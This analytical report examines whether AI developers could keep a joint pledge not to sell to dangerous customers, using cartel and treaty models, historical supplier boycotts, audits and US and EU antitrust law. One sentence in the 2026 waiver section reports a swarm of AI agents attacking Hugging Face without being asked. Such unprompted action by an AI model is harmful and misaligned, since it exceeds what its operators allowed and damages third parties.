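Both conditions take into account how a firm's own move changes the price. When a firm leaves a cartel of four, the remaining three hold back less output than the four did, so the firm that left sells at a lower price than the four had maintained.

In one example with identical firms, the only stable cartel has three members, no matter how many more firms the industry has. The example's equations give the profits below for an industry of ten firms, where 100 is each firm's profit without a cartel.

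| Members | Profit of each member | Profit of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 101.0 | 102.0 |
| 3 | 102.3 | 104.7 |
| 4 | 104.2 | 108.5 |
| 10 | 133.3 | No outsiders |

No firm gains by leaving or joining the cartel of three. A member earns 102.3 and would earn 102.0 if it left, while an outsider earns 104.7 and would earn 104.2 if it joined. All ten firms would earn more in a cartel of ten, but a firm that left it would earn 157.

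Environmental treaties have a similar problem, because no court can force countries to join. Barrett concluded in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that such treaties can achieve little when many countries share the resource. Without extra incentives, typically only two or three countries join, according to *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026).

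A simple model from *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why a member would keep or break the pledge. Suppose there are ten identical AI developers, and joining a non-sale pledge costs each one $50 million a month in lost sales. Each member's restraint is worth $20 million a month to every developer, inside or outside the pledge, because it reduces attacks and public anger at the industry.

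If only two developers joined the pledge, each would gain $40 million and pay $50 million, so both would do better without it. With three members, each gains $60 million, which is $10 million more than it pays. If one of the three left, the other two would lose money and quit too, leaving the first with nothing, so it stays. A fourth developer gets $60 million a month by staying out and would get only $30 million by joining.

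If all ten developers joined, each would gain $150 million a month, but that pledge would not last. A developer that left would gain $180 million a month. The other nine would still gain $130 million each, so they wouldn't carry out a threat to end the pledge.

Ten developers could sustain the pledge if joining cost each of them $190 million a month. Each would then gain only $10 million, and the others would lose money if one left. Barrett found more generally that large groups can sustain full cooperation only when they gain little from it. Negotiators can also attract more members by setting a modest target, but each member then commits to less.

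Real developers differ in how much revenue they would lose by keeping the pledge. One that earns most of its money from large, cautious companies loses little by refusing other customers, while one that is trying to catch up may need every customer. Members can also change these incentives by penalising outsiders, as Barrett argued trade clauses could. Unlike countries, firms can put their agreement in a contract and ask a court to enforce it, if the law allows such an agreement.

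### How quickly members must catch a cheat

A member that secretly sells to the buyers the others refuse still benefits from their restraint. In the pledge of three, it recovers $50 million a month in sales but loses the $20 million a month that its own restraint was worth to it, so it gains $30 million a month. When the others find out, the pledge collapses, and the member loses the $10 million a month that the pledge was worth to it.

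Call the monthly gain g, the later monthly loss b and the number of months before detection T. The discount factor, D, is the value today of a dollar due in a month. The gain from cheating is worth:

g + gD + … + gD^(T−1) = g(1 − D^T)/(1 − D)

The loss starts after T months and never ends, so it is worth:

bD^T + bD^(T+1) + … = bD^T/(1 − D)

Cheating does not pay if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means that bD^T ≥ g(1 − D^T). Rearranging gives:

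D^T ≥ g/(g + b)

With g at 30 and b at 10, the right-hand side is 0.75. The others must then catch the cheat within about 14 months if D is 0.98, or in less than three months if D is 0.90.

| Monthly gain from cheating (g) | Monthly value of the pledge (b) | Time to detect if D = 0.98 | Time to detect if D = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $10 million | 34 months | 6.6 months |
| $30 million | $10 million | 14 months | 2.7 months |
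| $90 million | $10 million | 5 months | 1 month |

Japan took about six years to admit that Toshiba Machine had broken CoCom's rules. With a delay that long, even the patient member in the table would cheat unless the pledge was worth more than three times as much to it per month as cheating.

A race between developers makes them less patient. When the monthly discount factor, D, is 0.98, a dollar due in a year is worth 78 cents today, and when D is 0.90 it is worth 28 cents. A developer's managers might reasonably use the lower figure if they believe that, each month, there is an 8 per cent chance that a rival's new model or a free one from China will make the pledge worthless. A race also increases the gain from cheating, since a developer can spend the extra revenue on chips while it still has a chance to lead.

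Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar effect in a model of two firms that choose how fast to develop AI. Patient firms are more likely to restrain themselves. If a firm can hide new capabilities for longer, it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, so restraint is harder to sustain. But when the risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium. Fear of such a disaster would probably do less to sustain a non-sale pledge, because a sale to a dangerous customer usually threatens other people more than it threatens the seller.

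A non-sale pledge has an advantage over an agreement to slow down because members have less to gain by breaking it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an AI agreement between two states is most stable when the first to break it gains the smallest increase in its chance of winning the race. A developer that secretly trains a stronger model may gain a decisive lead, while one that secretly serves a refused customer gains some revenue.

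Members could also make cheating more expensive by each depositing $300 million with an outside trustee, to be forfeited if an auditor catches them cheating. With g at 30 and b at 10, the deposit would raise the time allowed for detection from 14 months to 21 for the patient member and from less than three months to eight for the impatient one. The deposit makes more difference to the impatient member because it would lose the money at once, whereas the benefits of the pledge would have arrived gradually.

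### Pledges by other companies

Companies that make DNA to order already have a joint pledge to screen their sales. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London flat. Three years later five suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed to screen every order for a synthetic gene. Together they had 80 per cent of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009).

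The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022. To join, a company must show that it can screen orders, but EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) notes that nobody has to test it again. A member could let its screening lapse without the others noticing, so a lack of known breaches would be weak evidence that members are complying.

Outside sellers have filled part of the gap. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a report from the Washington non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites expert estimates that 20 per cent of synthetic DNA orders still go unscreened. The Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins University points out that some American companies and many foreign ones skip screening to save money, which gives them an advantage over companies that pay for it. IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* adds that screening makes up a growing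 share of a supplier's costs as DNA gets cheaper to make.

The consortium has nevertheless lasted for seventeen years. Its members probably lose few sales by refusing dangerous orders, because almost all their customers are legitimate laboratories. They also have a lot to lose if a terrorist uses their product.

Drug makers have refused a much more determined buyer, American prisons seeking drugs for executions. In 2011 the Danish company Lundbeck, which made the sedative pentobarbital, began to review American orders and refuse prisons in states that carried out executions. Buyers had to promise not to pass the drug on without Lundbeck's permission. Pfizer announced similar controls in 2016. By then more than twenty manufacturers had such restrictions, covering practically every approved source of the drugs used in executions. Each company set its own policy, partly under pressure from campaigners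 and European governments.

Prisons looked for ways around the restrictions. In 2017 the distributor McKesson accused Arkansas of obtaining a drug by hiding what it was for. McKesson went to court to get the drug back, but Arkansas carried out four executions that April. Other states bought from compounding pharmacies, small suppliers that mix drugs to order, and passed laws to keep their suppliers' names secret. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024.

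The drug makers kept their policies even though prisons could buy elsewhere. Prisons bought tiny quantities, so selling to them would have earned a drug maker almost nothing and put its reputation at risk. An AI developer would find it much harder to refuse a bank or a large software company. The drug makers' experience is therefore encouraging only for a pledge not to sell to buyers who spend little.

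In June 2020, during protests against police violence in the United States, three technology companies restricted their facial recognition products within four days. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon barred police from using its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law regulated it. Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021.

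The restrictions had limited effect because the three companies were not the main suppliers to the police. Specialists such as NEC, Idemia and Clearview AI kept selling. In 2023 IBM took a British government contract worth about £55 million for a biometrics system that included face matching. IBM said the contract was consistent with its promise, which had covered only "general purpose" products. A non-sale pledge with a similar qualifier would let its members claim the same exception.

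### AI companies' record on their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including promises to test their models, share information about risks and protect their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked how well the signatories had kept them. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

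The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13 per cent. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum scored at least 66 per cent, and none of the other ten companies did. This is mildly encouraging for a pledge among leading developers, although large companies that work closely with regulators may simply publish more.

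The signatories did worst at showing that they protected their weights, which matters a lot to a non-sale pledge. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17 and 22.9 per cent, but only the lower figure fits the companies' individual scores. Some firms may have good security that they prefer not to describe, and several hardly develop models at all. The scores measure how much the public could confirm, so they are a poor guide to how often companies broke their word.

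Some of the high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't make such content passed automatically. The two researchers who scored the companies initially disagreed on about a quarter of their judgements, often because the commitments were vague.

The commitments did not restrict sales, so buyers who were refused had no loophole to look for. Ee and O'Brien noted at the time, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, that the companies had not explained how they would decide whether to publish model weights. Meta already published some of its advanced models and most of the other companies did not, which probably made a common rule impossible.

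Companies have also failed to keep promises that were easy to check. At the Seoul summit in 2024, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a developer will test for severe risks and respond to any it finds. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories.

Developers that did publish frameworks have often weakened them since. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of these frameworks. Three-quarters of the changes that affected a commitment weakened or removed it. By a strict standard, developers' own accounts of their revisions did not identify 64 per cent of the changes, and they omitted weakenings more often than improvements. The direction is clear, but the exact percentages may be off because an AI model did the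 first round of coding and no second person checked it independently.

Members of a non-sale pledge would probably be more likely to weaken it than to break it. A developer that wants a particular customer can redefine "audit" or widen an exception and say that it still complies. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) warns that when one laboratory weakens its standards, the others face commercial pressure to follow. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found companies' safety frameworks so vague that it was hard to tell whether the companies had kept their commitments.

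Members can guard against this by requiring every member to agree to any change and by publishing a marked-up copy of each new version. Anthropic has published such copies for every revision of its main safety policy since version 2.2. But requiring unanimous consent would also let one member block a stricter rule, as in the Kimberley Process.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It has four layers of controls, which The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes in full:

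- Each company monitors its models during training and use, especially for risks involving hacking, biology and chemical threats, and makes sure that they don't break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

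The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the four layers into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal duties.

The text that The Tribune quotes mentions customers only as people whose trust the companies want to earn. It does not limit whom a company may serve, require it to identify its customers or mention resale. There is also no penalty for a company that falls short. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories have no common auditor or single testing method, so each can be assessed differently.

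The accord fits Barrett's prediction that a broad agreement will require little of its members. Monitoring and audits cost money, but they don't cause a signatory to lose customers to a rival. The signatories could add a rule on customers at one of their regular meetings, but it would not cover Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest resellers of AI models. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

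### What an auditor could check

An auditor with access to a member's sales records could check that every paying business had signed the safety terms and that the invoices matched the member's bank deposits. The auditor could also compare one member's customers with the buyers another member had refused, and report only the matches, so that neither member saw the other's full list.

Checking a random sample of customers would catch a careless member but probably not a deliberate cheat. Suppose a developer has 2,000 business customers and an auditor examines 200 of them every quarter. If 20 customers have not signed the terms, each audit has an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the developer has hidden a single forbidden customer, each audit has only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, so finding it would take ten audits on average, or two and a half years. That is too slow even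 for the patient member with 14 months.

The auditor can do much better by starting with customers' payments. A customer paying $30 million a month would be among the largest at most developers. If the auditor examines every large account each quarter, a cheat would have to split the customer into many small accounts or route the payments through a reseller. Either would require help from several employees, any of whom might report it, as happened in the Toshiba case.

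An auditor can learn much less from a developer's records about who is using an account. If the customer is a consultancy in Singapore, the auditor can read the contract and see the payments, but would have to visit the consultancy to learn whom it works for. There are too many personal subscriptions to examine one by one. And if the developer has licensed the weights, it has no record of who uses them after delivery.

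Evaluators embedded in a developer might notice things that a records audit would miss, such as the sales team asking for a waiver or engineers setting up a private version of a model for an unnamed customer. Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, though they would need a wider mandate to follow its sales. Customers with confidential projects might also object.

Developers can also watch one another, as exporters did under CoCom, and this is easier when there are few of them. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) makes this point about agreements between AI laboratories in general, but adds that having few participants does not remove the cost of verifying each deal. If a company that A has refused announces a product built on B's model, A will hear about it, but secret uses, such as work for a foreign army, are the least likely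 to be announced.

Members could also help the public judge them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report, six months after making a commitment, on the steps they took to keep it. A report on a non-sale pledge could give the number of buyers refused, waivers granted and accounts closed. If one member had granted forty waivers and the others two each, the others would know to send the auditor to that member.

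### When the government decides

A law binding every seller would remove several of these problems. No developer in the country could profit by staying out, and officials could demand records and fine violators.

US arrangements in mid-2026 only partly resemble such a law. An executive order of 2 June encouraged developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Earlier drafts had asked for 90 days. In August, leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but the administration decided not to publish it.

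Officials may have had more power than the word "voluntary" suggests. A developer that had just seen the government suspend Anthropic's models might reasonably have treated a request as an order. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration had begun to decide which organisations could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made through Glasswing and Daybreak. One person said that future releases to selected partners would need explicit government approval. A White House official denied this and said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports both accounts.

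The framework also left out many sellers. It reportedly covers only closed models, which excludes companies that publish their weights, and it doesn't cover foreign developers. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same week as the CNBC report. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, responded that the rest of the world "won't play by our rules" if America slows itself down. A national rule can stop American developers from undercutting one another, but buyers can still switch to foreign models unless the government also restricts what they may use.

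Critics object that officials end up choosing the customers. A company with early access to a powerful model can fix its software or build a product before a competitor without it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "de facto licensing regime", Fortune reported. In a letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition asked Trump to release the framework. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, wants a civilian agency to run the system in public.

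The administration's defenders can fairly reply that somebody has to decide when a model is too dangerous for general sale. Intelligence agencies know things about buyers that developers don't, and developers have their own reasons to favour large customers. These are reasons to give officials a say over dangerous buyers, but they don't justify hiding the criteria from everyone else. Legislators could write the conditions into law, leave developers to apply them and let a refused buyer appeal to a court or regulator.

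Governments can also strengthen a voluntary pledge without deciding who developers may sell to. In the United States, suppliers of synthetic DNA may skip screening, but recipients of federal research money have had to buy from suppliers that screen. Governments could similarly buy AI only from developers that join the pledge and pass its audits. If that business were worth another $20 million a month to the member in the earlier example, the value of the pledge to that member would rise from $10 million to $30 million a month. The other members would then have 34 months instead of 14 to catch a patient cheat, and more than six months instead of less than three to catch an impatient one.

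## Whether competitors may lawfully agree whom to refuse

Contracts, deposits and audits can keep companies to a pledge only if the pledge is legal. The main legal obstacle is competition law, which limits what rivals may agree about their sales. Lawyers use the term "group boycott" for an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone.

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Nearly every contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, are illegal per se, regardless of the parties' reasons or the actual effects. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs benefits to competition against harm, as the legal site Lawfare explains.

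The choice of test would matter to the software company that refused the audit, because under the rule of reason it would have to show that the joint refusal harmed competition and not just its own business. If it won, it could collect three times its loss. If that loss were $4 million, it could collect the whole $12 million from A, and A would have no right to make B and C pay a share.

### One seller's refusal

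A company acting alone has much more freedom to refuse customers. Colgate, the soap maker, told dealers what prices to charge and stopped supplying those that charged less. In 1919 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of criminal charges against the company. The Court said that a company that isn't trying to create or keep a monopoly may choose its own customers and announce in advance whom it will refuse.

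Anthropic can therefore ban Chinese-controlled customers on its own, and OpenAI could copy the rule the next day. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and matching behaviour alone is not enough. But a court can infer an unwritten agreement from private messages or from conduct that would make no sense unless rivals went along. If competitors signed a pledge, the plaintiff could use it as direct evidence of an agreement.

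Competitors can also lawfully share some facts about customers. In the 1920s, American cement makers offered builders a guaranteed price for a particular job. Some builders got guarantees from several makers for the same job and used the extra cement elsewhere when the price rose. The makers exchanged details of these contracts and lists of overdue debts. The Supreme Court found this lawful in 1925, partly because each maker still decided for itself how to treat a customer.

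On that reasoning, A can probably lawfully warn B and C that an account used a false address, which is close to what the Frontier Model Forum's members already do. A rule like the Nuclear Suppliers Group's, which would require B to consult A before serving a buyer A has refused, is riskier. The rule would still allow B to make the sale, but a court might conclude that B never made such sales in practice.

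### Boycotts that reached the Supreme Court

Dressmakers tried something like a pledge against distillation in the 1930s. The members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America made women's clothes and the textiles used in them. Their designs had no patent or copyright protection, and other firms sold cheaper copies. The members refused to supply any shop that sold copies or would not promise to stop. They sent "shoppers" to check the stores, and listed uncooperative retailers on red cards and cooperative ones on white cards. About 12,000 retailers signed up, more than half of them only because of the threat, according to the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941).

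The Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's order against the scheme. The Guild had argued that it was defending its members against a wrong, but the Court answered that competitors could not join together to punish copying even if it were illegal everywhere. That is a problem for developers that want to agree to cut off suspected distillers. They can each sue, close accounts and compare evidence, but a joint blacklist of companies that make cheaper rival models would look a lot like the Guild's red cards.

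An older case is closer to the terms that A, B and C wrote. Ten film companies with 60 per cent of the American business agreed to rent films only to cinemas that signed a standard contract sending disputes to arbitration. If a cinema defied an arbitration award, all ten could take action against it. In *Paramount Famous Lasky v. United States* (1930), the Supreme Court held that the agreement broke the Sherman Act. The Court accepted that arbitration might suit the industry well, but objected to the companies using their combined power to impose it.

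The Associated Press (AP), a cooperative that gathers news for its member newspapers, barred members from selling AP's news, or the breaking news of their own districts, to any newspaper outside the group. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Associated Press v. United States* (1945) records that this rule bound 1,179 of the country's 1,803 English-language dailies, which had 83 per cent of the circulation.

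A newspaper could join AP easily unless it competed with a member. Without that member's consent, a competitor had to win a majority vote of the members and pay 10 per cent of what AP's members in its local market had paid in since October 1900. A new morning paper in New York would have owed more than $1.4 million.

The Court held that the by-laws illegally restrained trade. AP could not defend them by pointing out that other agencies sold news or that a newspaper could survive without AP's. But the Court approved the lower court's decision not to condemn the no-sale rule on its own. The order suspended that rule only until AP stopped letting members block their competitors from joining. A group may therefore be able to keep its product for members if rivals can join on fair terms.

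In *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court considered an alleged joint refusal to supply gas for burners that lacked a safety seal. The American Gas Association tested gas burners and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. Radiant Burners, whose product did not get the seal, alleged that its competitors influenced the tests and that two gas companies refused to supply gas for its burners. A lower court dismissed the complaint, but the Supreme Court reinstated it because customers could not use the burner without gas, however good it was. Radiant still had to prove its allegations, so the case shows only that a joint refusal is not exempt from the Sherman Act just because it is based on a safety seal.

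The Court became more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office-supply shops in the Pacific Northwest owned a cooperative that bought goods in bulk. It expelled one of them, Pacific, without a hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative but lost its share of the profits. The Court refused to condemn the expulsion per se, because a buying group needs rules and most such groups lower costs. Per se condemnation would be appropriate only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that shops needed to compete.

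A year later, in a case about dentists, the Court said the per se rule had generally been limited to cases in which firms with market power boycott customers or suppliers to discourage them from dealing with a competitor.

### How a court might judge the three developers

A, B and C have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason. The software company is their customer and, as far as anyone knows, not their rival. They aren't trying to stop it from dealing with another seller, and they would serve it if it accepted the audit. Anyone can sign the terms, which makes the pledge look more like AP after the court order than before it.

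The film case points the other way. Like the film companies, A, B and C would be imposing terms through a joint refusal to deal, including terms such as an intrusive audit that a customer might have avoided if the companies had competed over them. The decision is almost a century old, and a court today would probably study the effects more closely, but the facts are uncomfortably similar.

A court that did so would ask what else the software company could buy. If Kimi K3.1 Pro does nearly everything the company needs, the developers have little power over it and their refusal does little harm to competition. The refusal is much harder to defend if nothing else comes close, so members' legal position is strongest when the pledge affects buyers least. Under AP, the existence of other suppliers isn't a complete defense, but courts have given it more weight since 1985.

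The argument is also weaker if the refused buyer competes with a member. For example, all three developers might sell programming assistants, while the software company uses their models to run a rival assistant. A could then be accused of using the audit to inspect a competitor's business or drive up its costs. An independent auditor who reports only whether the buyer passed and a fee proportional to the buyer's size would both reduce that worry. AP's joining fee, by contrast, grew with what its existing members had paid and had little to do with the cost of admitting a newcomer.

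If A, B and C also agree to impose flow-down terms, which require every customer to refuse the same buyers, they are recruiting thousands of companies into the boycott, as the Guild recruited retailers. A developer can usually justify such a clause in its own contracts as a way of controlling where its model goes, but it would have a harder time explaining why it had promised its competitors to include one.

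If the pledge excludes companies by ownership, developers can no longer use the best argument for it, that any outsider can gain access by signing, because a Chinese-controlled company would still be refused. They would have to defend the rule on national security grounds, and judges would probably ask why the developers, and not the government, had decided which nationalities were dangerous.

### Safety as a defence

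*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the leading case against the obvious defense of the pledge, that it prevents cyberattacks. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from quoting a price until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, badly designed buildings and endanger the public.

The Supreme Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the danger was real. Under the rule of reason, a defendant can argue that an agreement improves competition, but not that competition itself is bad for its industry, because Congress has already decided that question for the whole economy. The Court added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act.

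A, B and C would hurt their case if they told a judge that buyers would choose the developer with the weakest audit and that this would be dangerous, because the engineers made the same argument about a different product. A stronger argument is that common terms make the market work better. A bank may be more willing to buy if it knows that the seller's other customers aren't using the same service for attacks, and one recognised audit is cheaper for a buyer than three. Courts can weigh these benefits, though the benefits support sharing an audit more clearly than they support refusing everyone who lacks it.

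Judges also have reason to be wary of safety claims. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit learned that a private fire-safety code might approve plastic conduit. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic product. In 1988 the Supreme Court let a plastic conduit maker's antitrust claim stand. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition specialists, warns of a "long history" of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards.

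The law's strictness could nevertheless do harm. If a danger is real and each developer would lose its customers by acting alone, the rule in *Professional Engineers* leaves the problem to legislators, who may be slow. Nicholas Felstead, a competition lawyer, argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter even plainly beneficial cooperation (*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

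### When the refused buyer is abroad

US law gives developers more freedom to refuse foreign buyers. Under the Foreign Trade Antitrust Improvements Act of 1982, the Sherman Act covers export business only if the conduct has a direct, substantial and reasonably foreseeable effect on trade within the United States, on imports, or on the exports of someone doing business there. That effect must also give rise to the claim. In *Hoffmann-La Roche v. Empagran* (2004), the Supreme Court applied the Act to reject claims by foreign buyers who had overpaid a worldwide vitamin cartel, because it treated their losses abroad as independent of any harm in the United States.

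If A, B and C refused a hospital in Shanghai, the hospital would probably have no claim under the Sherman Act. A Chinese-owned company operating in Texas probably would have one, because the lost sale is American trade. An American tutoring firm might also have a claim if the pledge stopped it from selling its service in Hong Kong, since the law protects American exporters, but it could sue only over the harm to its export business.

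Refusing a foreign model developer is a harder case. Suppose the three agreed to cut off Moonshot, and American customers had to wait six months longer for its next model, a cheap alternative, as a result. Moonshot's defenders would call that a direct effect on American trade, while the three would say that too many steps separated the refusal from the customers' loss.

The Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918 lets American companies form an association solely to export, provided that the association doesn't restrain trade at home or hurt the exports of an American competitor. The Act covers only goods, wares and merchandise, so hosted access to a model almost certainly falls outside it. The Export Trading Company Act of 1982 created a certificate that covers services too. An agreement to refuse foreign customers would be a strange use of either law, since both were meant to promote exports.

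Neither statute affects foreign law. China's Anti-Monopoly Law expressly bans joint boycotts and applies to conduct abroad that restricts competition in China. American developers that sell nothing there may not worry much about a Chinese fine, but Google and others with staff or suppliers in the country might.

### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that may affect trade between member states and that have the object or effect of restricting competition in the EU. A pledge that breaks this rule is void, so the companies could not enforce it against one another. The European Commission can also fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover. The ban applies to companies based outside the EU if they carry out the agreement there, for instance by refusing a French buyer.

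In the most relevant case, three Slovak banks agreed among themselves to stop serving Akcenta, a Czech foreign-exchange company that was taking business from them, and closed its accounts. The banks said that Akcenta was operating in Slovakia without the licence it needed. In 2013 the EU's Court of Justice held that this was no defence, because enforcing the law was a job for public authorities and the banks could have complained to them. The same reasoning would apply to developers that agreed to cut off a rival suspected of fraud.

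European law does allow a defence that American law mostly lacks. Under Article 101(3), an agreement can escape the ban if the companies prove that:

- it improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress
- consumers get a fair share of the benefit
- every restriction in it is indispensable
- it doesn't eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products

In 1999 the Commission applied this exception to an agreement among washing machine manufacturers to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient models. The agreement removed some of the cheapest machines from the shops, but the Commission accepted that buyers would save on electricity and that society would gain from lower pollution.

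A, B and C could make a similar case for safety terms, but they would have to show that a joint refusal was indispensable. The Commission might ask why they couldn't publish the terms, recommend them to everyone and let each developer decide whether to insist on them. They could answer that buyers would then go to the least demanding seller, and they would have a chance to prove it, though the same answer could lose them the case in an American court.

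### The waiver dispute of 2026

In April 2026, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, would not comment specifically on the joint work by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic against copying, but said the division monitored such things (Semafor, *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*, 2026). In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated pause in development that Anthropic had raised as a possibility.

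The argument became public on 12 September, when Amodei published his plan for "pacing", or slowing how quickly AI models become more capable. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without being asked to. The first step of his plan, embedded evaluators, requires no agreement among rivals. The last step is for democracies to seek an understanding with authoritarian governments.

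The step between them, an agreement among developers on standards and pace, is the legally difficult one. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint at which a developer whose model can break into software on its own at a certain rate must pass agreed tests before going further. Competitors that agree to this are limiting what they produce, which is close to the kind of agreement courts condemn outright. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

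OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the aim but said that developers need not wait for an exemption to start work. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that the rules for AI "cannot be written by a small group of commercially aligned companies". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, said on 15 September that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He worried that new rules would keep small competitors out while the exemption let the large ones cooperate. The Indian Express notes that he was giving a personal opinion.

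Stanley Woodward, who oversees antitrust at the Justice Department, was more open. On 17 September he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern, and said none had asked for one. The administration was considering whether to update 2014 guidance on cybersecurity for the new threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The guidance reassures companies that they may share technical information about attacks.

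Jonathan Kanter, who held Woodward's antitrust role under President Biden, said that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. This is true of sharing an attacker's methods, but it doesn't help Amodei much. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the 2014 guidance does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter's view could simply mean that companies shouldn't make those agreements.

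The day after Woodward spoke, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their main evidence is that Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when leading developers signed a statement about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*).

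The suit looks difficult to win. Praising a rival's essay is weak evidence of a binding promise, and Amodei had written that parts of his plan needed government support. The subscribers would also have to show that they lost something while developers kept releasing better models. On 8 November, The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) still described the case as new, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

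The companies kept seeking a broad antitrust exemption, and by 7 October they had approached both Congress and federal regulators, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published the same day, called the request a "ruse". On 3 December the Justice Department published a memo about AI that restates companies' duties under existing law. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) mentions no antitrust waiver in the memo.

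All this concerns how fast developers build models, but some of it also applies to whom they sell to. The plaintiffs' argument that rivals may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous would be just as much of a problem for a non-sale pledge. The 2014 guidance would be even less reassuring, because it distinguishes technical details of attacks from sensitive business information, and a list of refused customers is business information.

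A non-sale pledge is legally safer in one respect, because A, B and C would still compete to build the best model and to win every buyer that had signed the terms. But it would attract plaintiffs who could more easily prove their losses. A refused company has the rejection letter and can count the contracts it lost, while a subscriber can hardly say what a slower Claude has cost her.

### Getting permission

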